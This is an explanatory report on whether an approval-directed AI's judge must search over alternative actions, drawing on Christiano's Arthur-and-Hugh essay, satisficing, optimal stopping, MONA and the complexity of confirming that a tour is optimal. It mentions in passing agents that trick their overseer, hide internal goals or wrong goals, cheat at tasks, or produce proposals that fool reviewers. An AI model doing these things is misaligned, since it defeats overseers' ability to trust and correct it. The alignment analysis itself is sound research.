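# Whether judging a proposed action requires searching over alternative actions

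## The approval-directed agent and the question about its judge

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each one after thinking it over. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to systems that pursue goals. Whether it is an alternative depends partly on how the agent predicts the ratings. If the overseer approves an action only when nothing clearly better is available, an accurate prediction may require searching for better actions. The component that makes the prediction would then look much like the planner Christiano hoped to do without.

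### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI, Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the expected rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Formally, Arthur takes the action a that maximizes E[R(a)], where R(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would settle on for a, and E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

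Most of the time, Hugh's ratings are hypothetical and the real Hugh is doing other things, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Relying on Hugh's approval limits how good Arthur's actions can be, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. An Arthur who plays chess makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may differ from the moves that are good. Christiano replies that the hypothetical Hugh can be much more capable than the real one, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants, and more time to think than any practical decision allows. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as how a chess program explores the tree of possible continuations, and let those steps determine the final move.

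The agent needs a stand-in for Hugh, which this report calls the approval predictor. It is the learned part of the agent that estimates the overseer's rating of a given action. Christiano sketches an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, a question-answering system assigns probabilities to English sentences, and the programmer asks it what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good action a is. In the hard version, the predictor has only examples of actions with Hugh's ratings and must extrapolate to new actions. This report uses "judge" more broadly, for any person, approval predictor, language model or other system that issues the verdict on a proposed action.

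A similar idea appears in current work on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that optimizes an AI system's actions one at a time against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about the method.

### Why a planner inside the predictor would matter

Building a goal-directed agent requires specifying which outcomes are good. Christiano thinks this is too demanding, and points out in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that judging a whole future might mean judging billions of years of it, including worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. An overseer who judges an action needs to know only what the AI system knows. Suppose the system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the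 diamond, given the system's evidence and the time the system has to think, and doesn't have to find out where it actually is.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. A capable agent with the wrong goal works against its users and has reason to hide it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just behaves carelessly too, and somebody notices. Christiano extends this hope to act-based agents, which also include agents that imitate the user or infer the user's short-term preferences. On his Arbital page about them, he pictures the right behaviour at the centre of a huge crater of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do.

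A planner inside the predictor particularly threatens that second hope. In a comment on the same page, Christiano paraphrases the danger described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of his approach. A predictor of humans might learn the generalization that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong version of "utility", and then rate a catastrophe highest because it scores best on the wrong version. To a human, Christiano says, that would be a comically bad prediction of what a human endorses, so he thinks the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to recognize this. But he allows in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that an approval-seeking agent might well infer what its overseer wants and act on that. In the original essay he also concedes that Arthur "may have goals after all, on the inside". He answers that Arthur could choose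 his internal steps by approval as well, but calls the possibility of avoiding internal goals probably the most important follow-up question.

*Abstract approval-direction* defines an optimizer as a box that takes in a description of a function f and returns some x for which f(x) is high. Arthur, as described, has one such box, and f is the approval predictor. The optimizer is the hard and worrying part of the machine. If computing f for a single action requires running another optimizer, then the function that was supposed to control the machine contains that part too.

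### The two claims

For example, a firm in London has software that drafts travel plans and a manager who approves them. An employee must be at a client's office in Edinburgh at two on Tuesday afternoon. The software proposes a flight on Monday evening and a night in a hotel, for £310.

Whether the manager should approve the plan depends on the trains. The plan wastes £220 and an evening if a £90 train on Tuesday morning arrives at noon, but it is sensible if the railway is on strike. The flight and hotel are the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell which case applies by examining the plan alone. A manager who considers the matter at length, as the hypothetical Hugh does, will therefore check a timetable.

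To be accurate, an approval predictor in the manager's place must score the plan low on an ordinary Tuesday and high on a strike day, so its output has to vary with whether a better option exists. On a familiar route, it might be able to rely on past cases. According to the first claim, on a trip unlike anything in its training data, it can only tell whether a better option exists by planning, which means generating rival options (other actions available in the same situation) that nobody supplied, scoring them, and comparing them with the proposal. The predictor also has to be better at planning if the overseer is better at finding rivals.

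A broader form of this argument covers any prediction of human behaviour. *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice's page of notes on the dispute, quotes the view that a system able to predict a human in a room must contain "some kind of consequentialist machinery", meaning machinery that selects things by their expected consequences. In the discussion under *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one contributor argues that the model which best fits the data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that heuristics aren't. Another replies that people make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, and that the argument only works if one imagines an advanced agent already trapped in the box. The version about ratings seems stronger, because people do many predictable things without planning, whereas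 a verdict of "nothing clearly better is available" is a claim about the whole set of options.

The second claim is that the judge can score a proposed action without any search, because scoring one given action is a smaller task than finding a good one. Whoever drafted the Edinburgh plan had to find a flight and a hotel that fitted together. The judge receives the finished plan and can read off the price, the arrival time and the distance from the hotel to the client. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among his reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and called it a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research.

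Christiano calls evaluating actions "a much more modest goal" than evaluating an entire future. He is not comparing it with producing an action. His diamond example even assumes an overseer who thinks at least as long as the AI system does, on at least as much evidence. The example therefore supports the claim that a judge needs no more thinking time or evidence than the agent has, but gives no reason to think a judge could manage with less.

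The principle also has exceptions, some of which its advocate Leike grants in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike's examples are that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is much easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since they are hard to produce without the secret key but easy for everyone to verify. Leike's considered position is that the principle holds for academic research, which is a narrower claim than "across many domains" and easier to defend.

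Two further objections concern the quality of the judge's verdicts. A commenter in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer, so evaluation loses its advantage. Arthur's procedure selects proposals this way. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises the case of an AI system whose plans for new technology use concepts the supervisor has never met, so a learned imitation of the supervisor would have no basis for judging them. These are serious problems for anyone relying on a judge, but they don't show that a judge must search, and a judge that did search could still be fooled.

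Both claims can be true if they concern different verdicts. Hugh may well judge £310 for a flight and a hotel to be a decent plan by looking at the plan alone, but he would need the timetable to tell whether there is a clearly better one. Which verdict his rating expresses depends on the rule he rates by, and Christiano leaves room for ratings that mix the two. In a comment on Arbital, he imagines a user who tells an AI system to paint all the cars pink. The system treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Effectiveness at getting the cars painted is one consideration among several, and large side effects are another. A judge can object to those side effects without knowing a better way to paint the cars.

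### What counts as search, and where it happens

People on both sides use "search" for two quite different activities. One is search over alternatives, which means looking for other options besides the proposal, as the manager does when she opens the timetable. The other is look-ahead, which means working out what would follow from the proposal itself. For example, if the flight lands at 10:15 and the hotel desk closes at 11:00, an hour's delay would leave the employee unable to check in.

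The line between looking ahead and comparing alternatives is not entirely clear, because looking ahead involves further choices. If the flight is late, the employee could phone the hotel or find another one, and how bad the delay is depends on which she would do. Looking ahead from a chess move means working through the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. That search can be enormous even if it never includes an alternative to the original move. How much look-ahead a judge needs depends on what it cares about. Christiano notes that one can have preferences over a chess move itself (castling looks best), over its consequences (keep the bishop) or over the outcome of the game, and each of these requires more look-ahead than the last. So evidence that a judge looks ahead, even very deeply, doesn't establish that it compares the proposal with alternatives.

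Timing makes a separate distinction. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two players of tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations on the assumption that the opponent always replies as well as possible. The other reads its move from a giant lookup table. They play identically, yet only the first searches during the game. The table's entries had to come from somewhere, of course, and a search would be the obvious source. An approval predictor could resemble either player, which gives four combinations:

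| | During training | At each run |
|---|---|---|
| **Search over alternatives** | The manager compared thousands of past trips with the trains; from her verdicts the predictor learned to score flights on this route low | The predictor goes through Tuesday's trains and compares them with the flight |
| **Look-ahead** | Past late arrivals ended in missed check-ins; the predictor learned to score late flights low | The predictor works out what an hour's delay on Monday would lead to |

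The first claim is about the top right cell. A predictor in the top left cell benefits from search without doing any itself, but it does poorly in unfamiliar cases. For example, if no past trip fell on a strike day, it will rate the flight lower than it should.

Three parts of the travel firm's system could do the searching. The manager, who is the overseer, may check the trains before she signs. The software's approval predictor estimates her rating of a single itinerary. An outer loop around the predictor drafts, say, forty itineraries, gets a score for each and submits the one with the highest score.

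The outer loop searches over alternatives by design; Christiano says that the program loops over each action. Some readers thought this defeated the proposal's purpose. Rice quotes one who asked, "Wasn't the whole point that we want to avoid such goal-direction?", and another who observed that picking the action with the highest approval still maximizes a score. In Rice's reconstruction of Christiano's reply, the loop considers single actions and never whole sequences, so the agent would carry out a series of steps that ends in tricking the overseer only if each step earned high approval by itself. That reply concerns the loop, and its merits would be the same if the predictor were a lookup table.

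Search by the overseer is harmless in itself. Hugh is a person, and Christiano wants him to think hard about the options. Hugh's search raises the standard that the predictor has to meet, but the predictor can match his verdicts without repeating his search, just as the lookup table matches minimax without searching. The remaining dispute is about whether the predictor searches.

Because the loop compares the scores, the predictor can score each of the forty itineraries separately, which takes forty scorings. If it instead scored all forty before each verdict, it would perform 1,600 scorings, unless it stored results between runs, and the ranking would be the same. Comparison inside the judge therefore seems unnecessary as long as the loop's list is good. But if all forty itineraries are flights, the loop will submit the best flight, and the train will be considered only if the judge searches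 beyond the list.

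## Three ways an overseer can rate an action

A manager who gives the Edinburgh flight a high score may mean that it is a good plan, that it is good enough to sign, or that nothing clearly better is available. Her meaning determines how much an approval predictor has to know about the alternatives. In Christiano's essay on Arbital, Hugh is at first asked only how good the action is, which could mean any of the three.

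### The rules

Let u(a) be the overseer's estimate of how good action a is. She can turn it into a rating in any of these ways:

| Rule | Rating of action a |
|---|---|
| Absolute rating | u(a) |
| Threshold rating | Approve if u(a) ≥ t, where the overseer fixes the level t beforehand |
| Best-option test | Approve if u(a) ≥ max u(a′) − ε, where a′ ranges over all available actions and ε is the margin |

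Suppose the travel firm cares only about money, so u is minus the price. The flight and hotel are worth −310 and the Tuesday train is worth −90. The absolute rating of the flight is −310 whether or not the trains are running, so a threshold of −350, equivalent to a budget of £350, approves the flight on any day. The best-option test with a margin of £50 rejects it on an ordinary Tuesday, because −310 is less than −90 − 50. On a strike day, the test approves the flight if no other plan costs less than £260.

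Only the best-option test's formula includes other actions. Estimating u(a) can still require a lot of look-ahead, but only about the flight.

A larger margin lets the judge ignore more rivals, because a rival changes the verdict only if it beats the proposal by more than ε. When the proposal costs £310 and the margin is £50, every plan under £260 matters. With a margin of £200, only plans under £110 matter, and the manager can ignore other flights. With a margin of £250, only plans under £60 matter, and if she knows that nobody gets from London to Edinburgh for less than that, she can approve the flight without looking at anything else. More generally, if no action can be worth more than some known bound B, every proposal worth at least B − ε passes. For those proposals, the best-option test is a threshold rating with t = B − ε. For proposals below that level, confirming that no rival beats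 them by more than ε can take a great deal of searching.

It also matters which actions the maximum covers. The economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) distinguishes the actions open to a chooser from the smaller set the chooser considers. A manager can easily tell which of five itineraries in front of her is best, but the best-option test covers every itinerary open to her.

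### When the comparison cancels out

Suppose Hugh rates each action by how far it falls short of the best one. His rating is u(a) − M, where M stands for max u(a′). This looks as though it would force Arthur to find the best action before he could predict the rating of any other. But Arthur only uses the ratings to choose between actions, and for any two actions a and b,

[u(a) − M] − [u(b) − M] = u(a) − u(b).

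M is the same for every action Hugh might rate in a given situation, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, and Arthur takes the same action as he would if Hugh had reported u(a). For example, if the software has found flights at £310, £340 and £420, their absolute ratings are −310, −340 and −420. Relative to the £90 train, their ratings are −220, −250 and −330, so the £310 flight ranks first either way.

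The argument also holds under uncertainty. The expected rating is E[u(a)] − E[M], and E[M] is again the same for every action, so Arthur can rank the actions correctly without estimating M. An overseer can therefore report just u(a), so that the predictor doesn't have to compare the action with its alternatives, without changing how an agent ranks its options.

But she has to leave M out of her ratings. If the training examples contain u(a) − M, the predictor still has to distinguish an ordinary Tuesday from a strike day. The cancellation is therefore an argument about how Hugh should rate actions, and it doesn't show that people's existing ratings are free of comparisons.

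It also doesn't help a manager who must approve or reject a single itinerary. Whether the flight is within £50 of the best plan depends on M, and M doesn't cancel out because there is no second score to compare.

The argument also doesn't cover options missing from the agent's list. In the example with three flights, the £310 flight wins under both ratings. But an agent that sees the relative rating of −220 can infer that a much better plan exists and look for it, whereas it can't infer this from −310. One could fix this by adding "keep looking" to the list of actions. Hugh would then have to rate that action, and its value depends on what the agent would find. So he would still have to consider the missing options, though only by estimating how good they are likely to be.

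Some overseers have no u(a) to report. *House Selling and Buying, Snell's Envelope*, a page of worked problems, describes a house buyer who has no absolute benchmark and can only rank each house against the ones he has already visited. Simon similarly mentions that a person may have no common scale for jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and pleasantness. Such a judge needs rivals to produce a score at all, and a rating like "second best of the five I've seen" depends on the other four. If Hugh compares one proposal with four good rivals and another with four bad ones, the ranks can put the two proposals in the wrong order.

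### Christiano's bridge

In "How should Hugh rate?", Christiano says that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple environments, Hugh can give the best action 1 and all the others 0, which is the best-option test with a margin of zero. This works well if Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh will say, since Arthur then does whatever Hugh would have told him to do. Christiano says that ratings between 0 and 1 are for the more usual case, in which Arthur is unsure.

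Christiano illustrates the problem with a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse if he drives across, and he thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Christiano doesn't assign values to the outcomes, so suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1000. The table shows the rating Hugh would give in each case and the average rating Arthur expects.

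| Rule and action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Absolute rating: cross | 1 | −1000 | −9.01 |
| Absolute rating: detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value minus best value: cross | 0 | −1000.9 | −10.009 |
| Value minus best value: detour | −0.1 | 0 | −0.099 |

If Hugh rates the best action 1 and the rest 0, Arthur drives across the bridge, because crossing is very probably the best action. If Hugh reports each action's value instead, Arthur takes the detour. He also takes it if Hugh subtracts the best action's value from each, and the detour's lead is 9.91 in both cases, as the cancellation argument predicts. So Arthur crosses under the yes-or-no rating because it gives a needless detour and a fatal crossing the same 0, not because it compares actions with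 their rivals.

Widening the margin does not reliably change the result. With a margin of 0.15, the detour passes whether or not the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 1 and it narrowly beats crossing. If the detour were worth 0.8, it would fail whenever the bridge held, and Arthur would again choose to cross. In the original example, a threshold of 0.8 favours the detour and one of 0.95 favours crossing. The −1000 does not affect any of these results.

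The yes-or-no rule also penalizes a kind of caution that Christiano wants. He says Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh in high-stakes settings. Suppose Arthur can phone Hugh and then take the better route, but the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.02. Phoning is worth 0.98 if the bridge holds and 0.88 if it doesn't, or 0.979 on average, more than either driving option. But someone who already knows whether the bridge will hold can always name a better action, so phoning never gets a 1.

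Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can give a rating of 1 to the action that is best *ex ante*, given what Arthur knows at the time. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Hugh can also base the ratings on the value of the possible outcomes, with a very bad rating for crossing an unsafe bridge and a small penalty for too much caution.

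Both remedies stop Arthur from crossing, but picking the best action *ex ante* still requires the judge to compare it with every alternative, while reporting values does not. By the cancellation argument, the "small penalty" for caution can be a lower value for the detour. Hugh can combine the remedies by reporting each action's expected value given Arthur's evidence, which is −9.01 for crossing and 0.9 for the detour. These ratings are absolute, so someone who follows Christiano's advice this way doesn't need the best-option test.

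Absolute ratings have a practical drawback when they must fit between 0 and 1, because rare disasters take up nearly all of the scale and leave little room to distinguish everyday choices. Suppose a collapse scores 0, a safe crossing scores 1, and the detour scores about 0.9999. If the bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and a predictor with a typical error of 0.001 can still rate it below the detour. But if the bridge is certain to hold, the two ratings differ by only about 0.0001, which is too small for the predictor to detect.

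### A threshold in place of unseen rivals

A threshold rating doesn't compare the action with alternatives, but somebody has to choose the threshold t, and a sensible choice reflects which alternatives are likely to be available. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon defends this approach, even though $25,000 is better than $16,000, because offers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before hearing the next.

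Economists call it satisficing when a chooser takes the first option that reaches a set level without checking whether a better one exists. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, he reduced the lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100. Much of the remaining work is look-ahead, in which the player picks a promising move, works through the opponent's replies, and tries another move only if one of the replies spoils the first. Someone who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether a different move would also force mate.

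Optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to stop looking, gives a formula for the level. Suppose it costs c to find one more option, whose value X is uncertain. A searcher who already holds an option worth z gains max(X − z, 0) from one more look, because she can keep what she has if the new option is worse. The reservation value is the z at which the expected gain just pays for the look:

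E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

She should accept anything above z and keep looking if she has only found options below it.

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on such problems, works this out for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected gain is the integral of (x − z) from z to 1, which is (1 − z)²/2. Setting it equal to c gives z = 1 − √(2c), for c up to 1/2. When c is 0.02, z is 0.8. One new option in five beats 0.8, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain from another look is 0.02, which equals c. The chapter also proves that z is the same whether or not the searcher can go back to earlier offers.

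A judge that knows this number can approve a plan worth 0.85 without generating any alternatives. But its approval doesn't mean the plan would pass the best-option test. Suppose there are forty other plans, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that none of them beats 0.85 by more than 0.05 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. So a clearly better plan almost certainly exists, even though looking for it isn't worth the effort.

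An overseer who accounts for the effort of looking should be content with that. Christiano's hypothetical Hugh may not be, because looking takes him so little effort. If each look subtracts 0.0002 from the value he ends up with, his reservation value is 0.98. As that deduction falls to zero, the reservation value rises to 1, the most that any plan could be worth. So if Hugh judges Arthur by deducting only for his own imaginary looks, he applies something close to the best-option test. If he deducts for the effort Arthur would really need to find another plan, the lower threshold is the right one.

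Rival actions also come from different sources, some more promising than others. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gives each source a reservation value. The searcher explores sources in descending order of this value and stops once the best option found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unexplored source. If a source costs c to explore and yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing useful, its reservation value is R − c/p.

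The travel manager can apply this formula to the train option. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of finding a £90 train that arrives in time, and looking it up takes £10 worth of her time. The reservation value is −90 − 10/0.5 = −110, so she should sign any plan that costs up to £110 and check the timetable for anything more expensive. If she hears that a strike is almost certain and lowers her estimate to 4%, the value becomes −90 − 10/0.04 = −340, and she can sign the £310 plan based on her belief about how a search would turn out, without searching.

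That belief needs to capture the best a source might offer, because the average can mislead. Weitzman imagines a research department with two candidate technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop, and would save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7, yet the best strategy is to develop omega first. The reservation values are about 56 for alpha and 58 for omega, so someone who already had a saving of 57 should investigate omega but not alpha. Similarly, a judge that knows what a typical alternative is like may still set its threshold too low if it has missed a small chance of an excellent one.

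### When the threshold is out of date

The level of 0.8 is right for plans worth between 0 and 1. Suppose today's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a look still costs 0.02. The expected gain from another look is now (2 − z)²/4, so the reservation value is 2 − √0.08, or about 1.72. A judge that keeps to 0.8 approves the first plan above 0.8, which is worth 1.4 on average. About three quarters of the plans it approves are worth less than 1.72. After search costs, the firm averages 1.37 instead of the 1.72 it could have had.

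Setting the threshold too high is just as bad as setting it too low. If today's plans only range from 0 to 0.5, the right threshold is about 0.36, and a judge with a threshold of 0.8 rejects every plan for ever. Similarly, if a strike pushes the price of every trip above £110, a manager who refuses any trip costing more than that will approve none.

A threshold can replace comparison with unseen alternatives only if the judge knows roughly what those alternatives are worth in the present situation. Simon illustrates this with a house seller. The seller's best acceptance price on a given day equals the sale price he can expect if he refuses that day's offers and sets his later prices well. To calculate it, he needs almost complete information about the probability of offers on every later day, far more than he needs to apply the price once he has it.

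A seller who lacks this information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. More generally, Simon suggests that people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of work on such rules. They conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective when they aren't. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) also drops Weitzman's assumption of known probabilities, because people often lack them when choices are complex and unfamiliar. This work is encouraging for using thresholds to make choices, but an approval predictor facing a single proposal on an unfamiliar trip is worse off than the house seller because it hasn't seen a run of offers to learn from.

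A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate N of them, score each with a reward model (a network trained to predict how much people will like an answer), and return the highest-scoring one. This is the same outer loop as in the travel software, with the reward model as the judge. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) wanted to stop generating as soon as an answer was good enough. They found that no fixed score threshold worked for every prompt, because even with the same model, the median score differed widely across 100 prompts.

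For each prompt, the method generates a minimum number of answers, fits a curve to the scores above the median, and uses the curve to estimate how good the best answers are likely to be. It calculates a cautious reservation value from this estimate and stops generating once the best score so far exceeds it. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, it needed 15–35% fewer answers at the stricter quality targets than generating a fixed number N to reach the same quality.

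The standard is a hybrid of the threshold rating and the best-option test. An answer is fully acceptable if it scores at least as well as the 99th percentile of the answers the model would give to that prompt. Below that level, the chance of acceptance falls smoothly, to about 54% for an answer one point short. The rule compares each answer with what the model can produce, but nobody has to find the best possible answer.

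This gives some support to the view that judging an unfamiliar case requires alternatives, since the method has to generate several answers before it can set the level. But it needs only a sample large enough to estimate how good the answers get. The outer loop supplies that sample, while the reward model scores each answer separately.

### State value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, has standard names for these quantities. Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the agent's usual policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy might take in s. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) defines the advantage as the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

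Suppose the travel software currently proposes the £310 flight three times out of four and the £90 train otherwise. The state value is −255, the flight's advantage is −55 and the train's is +165. If the software learns to always propose the train, the state value rises to −90, the train's advantage falls to 0 and the flight's falls to −220. The ratings change even though the prices don't, because the baseline is what the agent usually does.

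*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes modeling human trainers' feedback as the advantage. A trainer may praise an improvement at first and stop once it becomes routine. A survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), contrasts this with an older model in which feedback depends only on the action's quality, which corresponds to an absolute rating. Which model describes people better is an empirical question, but predicting advantages requires keeping track of a baseline, unlike predicting absolute ratings.

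The baseline can be fairly easy to compute. Finding V(s) for a fixed policy requires looking ahead to see how well that policy does, but not checking whether another policy would do better. MONA, the training method that rewards an agent one step at a time, makes use of this. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push a box into a hole. The researchers computed approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, so they didn't have to search for a better one. Even when they added a lot of random error to the approval, they could still find a training set-up in which the agent did the task well without cheating.

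The cancellation argument also applies to MONA. At each step the agent maximizes the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which measures improvement over a baseline, V(s). This baseline is the same for every action the agent could take in s. The best action would therefore stay the same if the overseer reported only the prospects after each action, without comparing them with what the agent would otherwise have done.

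For a yes-or-no verdict the baseline can't be dropped, and the best-option test requires a more demanding one. If the policy always takes the best action, V(s) equals the highest available Q(s,a). Call this optimal value V\*(s). Taking Q under the same optimal policy as the overseer's u, the best-option test becomes

approve if Q(s,a) ≥ V\*(s) − ε.

The reservation value has the same form. In the house-selling problem, this value of 0.8 is what it is worth to the seller to keep looking and stop at the right time.

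Written this way, the best-option test no longer refers to any particular alternative. The judge needs one number for the proposal and one for the situation. It might estimate the second from general features of the trip, such as a busy route and an ordinary weekday, much as an experienced manager knows that getting to Edinburgh should cost about £100 without thinking of a particular train. V\*(s) is defined as a maximum over actions, but a judge that has learned to estimate it doesn't have to compute that maximum each time.

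How accurate the estimate must be depends on the case. On the ordinary Tuesday, the flight is £220 worse than the train, so a judge with a £50 margin correctly rejects the flight even if it overestimates the cost of the best plan by £150. On a strike day, the flight may be the best plan, and then a judge that underestimates the best plan's cost by £60 will wrongly reject the flight.

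## How hard it is to confirm that no better option exists

An experienced manager's sense that a trip to Edinburgh should cost about £100 is only an estimate. To be certain that a plan passes the best-option test, she would have to show that no available plan beats it by more than the margin. Computer scientists have studied this kind of confirmation closely. Their standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start.

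### A tour and its rivals

Suppose someone proposes a tour of 20 cities. A judge can use a threshold rating and check only that the tour is under 1,000 miles. This means adding up 20 distances, which takes a minute or two.

Whether the tour is the shortest depends on every other tour as well. From a fixed starting city, the other 19 cities can be visited in 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, different tours. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would need almost two years to measure them all. For 30 cities it would need about 140 trillion years.

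No single tour can confirm the claim that the proposed tour is the shortest, but a single shorter one can refute it, and the judge can check that tour's length with 20 additions.

Complexity theory studies how much work problems require. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a tour under 1,000 miles?" is in NP because any such tour proves that the answer is yes. A question belongs to co-NP if every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. "Is this tour the shortest?" is in co-NP because a shorter tour proves that it isn't. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP and co-NP differ, but nobody has proved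 either.

Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether a given tour can be improved is NP-complete. The question is in NP, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other question in NP. The opposite question, whether a given tour is the shortest, is therefore co-NP-complete. De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, gives a second proof that this question is co-NP-complete.

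The 1977 proof uses a puzzle about a map on which roads join only some pairs of cities. The solver gets a route that visits every city once but ends at a city with no road back to the start, and has to decide whether the map also contains a round trip that visits every city once. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz first show that this puzzle is NP-complete even though the solver already has the one-way route. They then set the distance between two cities to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. With 20 cities, adding the return to the start turns the one-way route into a tour of length 19 + 2 = 21. Any shorter tour would have length 20 and use only roads, so the tour of 21 can be improved exactly when the map contains a round trip. A judge who could always tell whether such a tour was the shortest could therefore solve the puzzle.

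Allowing a margin doesn't make the worst case easier. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved the same result for any percentage, so it is just as hard to decide whether a tour exceeds the shortest by more than 500%. In the 500% version, the distance between two cities with no road is 102. The closed route, with length 121, is either the shortest tour or more than six times as long as the shortest.

Ordinary distances don't behave like this, because going from one city to another through a third is never shorter than going direct. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz point out that under this restriction, fast algorithms can produce tours at most 50% longer than the shortest. A judge that accepts any tour within that 50% margin could run one of these algorithms, which is still a search over alternatives, and compare the proposal with the single tour it returns. If that tour has length 300, the shortest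 tour is between 200 and 300 long, so any proposal up to 300 passes and any proposal over 450 fails. The comparison doesn't settle the cases in between.

A large number of alternatives doesn't by itself make it hard to confirm that an action is best. The 1977 paper's job-scheduling example amounts to a workshop with 20 hours, which it can spend on one 20-hour job or on any 20 of 40 one-hour jobs. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the short jobs. To confirm that the long job is the best choice, a judge only has to check that the 20 best-paid short jobs don't earn more in total.

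Comparing an action only with similar alternatives can miss much better ones. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, constructed maps with exactly one shortest tour and a huge number of bad tours that no small change improves. With 80 cities, there are about 186 million second-best tours. These can be arbitrarily long, and improving any of them means changing at least 30 of its 80 legs, so a judge who tried every change of fewer than 30 legs would approve them all. Trying every small change also takes a lot of work, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 legs of a 100-city tour to replace. Marx, in *Searching the k-change neighborhood for TSP is W[1]-hard*, shows that, under standard assumptions, finding the best tour within a given number of changes essentially requires going through them all.

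### Certificates and bounds

A judge can sometimes rule out all the rivals at once with the help of a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. Suppose the task is to maximize 3x + 2y, where x + y can be at most 4 and x can be at most 2. Someone proposes x = 2 and y = 2, which scores 10. Infinitely many other pairs satisfy the two limits. To show that none of them scores higher, multiply the first limit by 2 and the second by 1, and add the results:

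2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 2, so 3x + 2y ≤ 10.

The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. Finding them is itself an optimization problem, since most multipliers prove nothing useful, but whoever proposes the solution can find them. The judge only has to do the multiplication and doesn't need to trust the proposer, because bad multipliers would not give 10.

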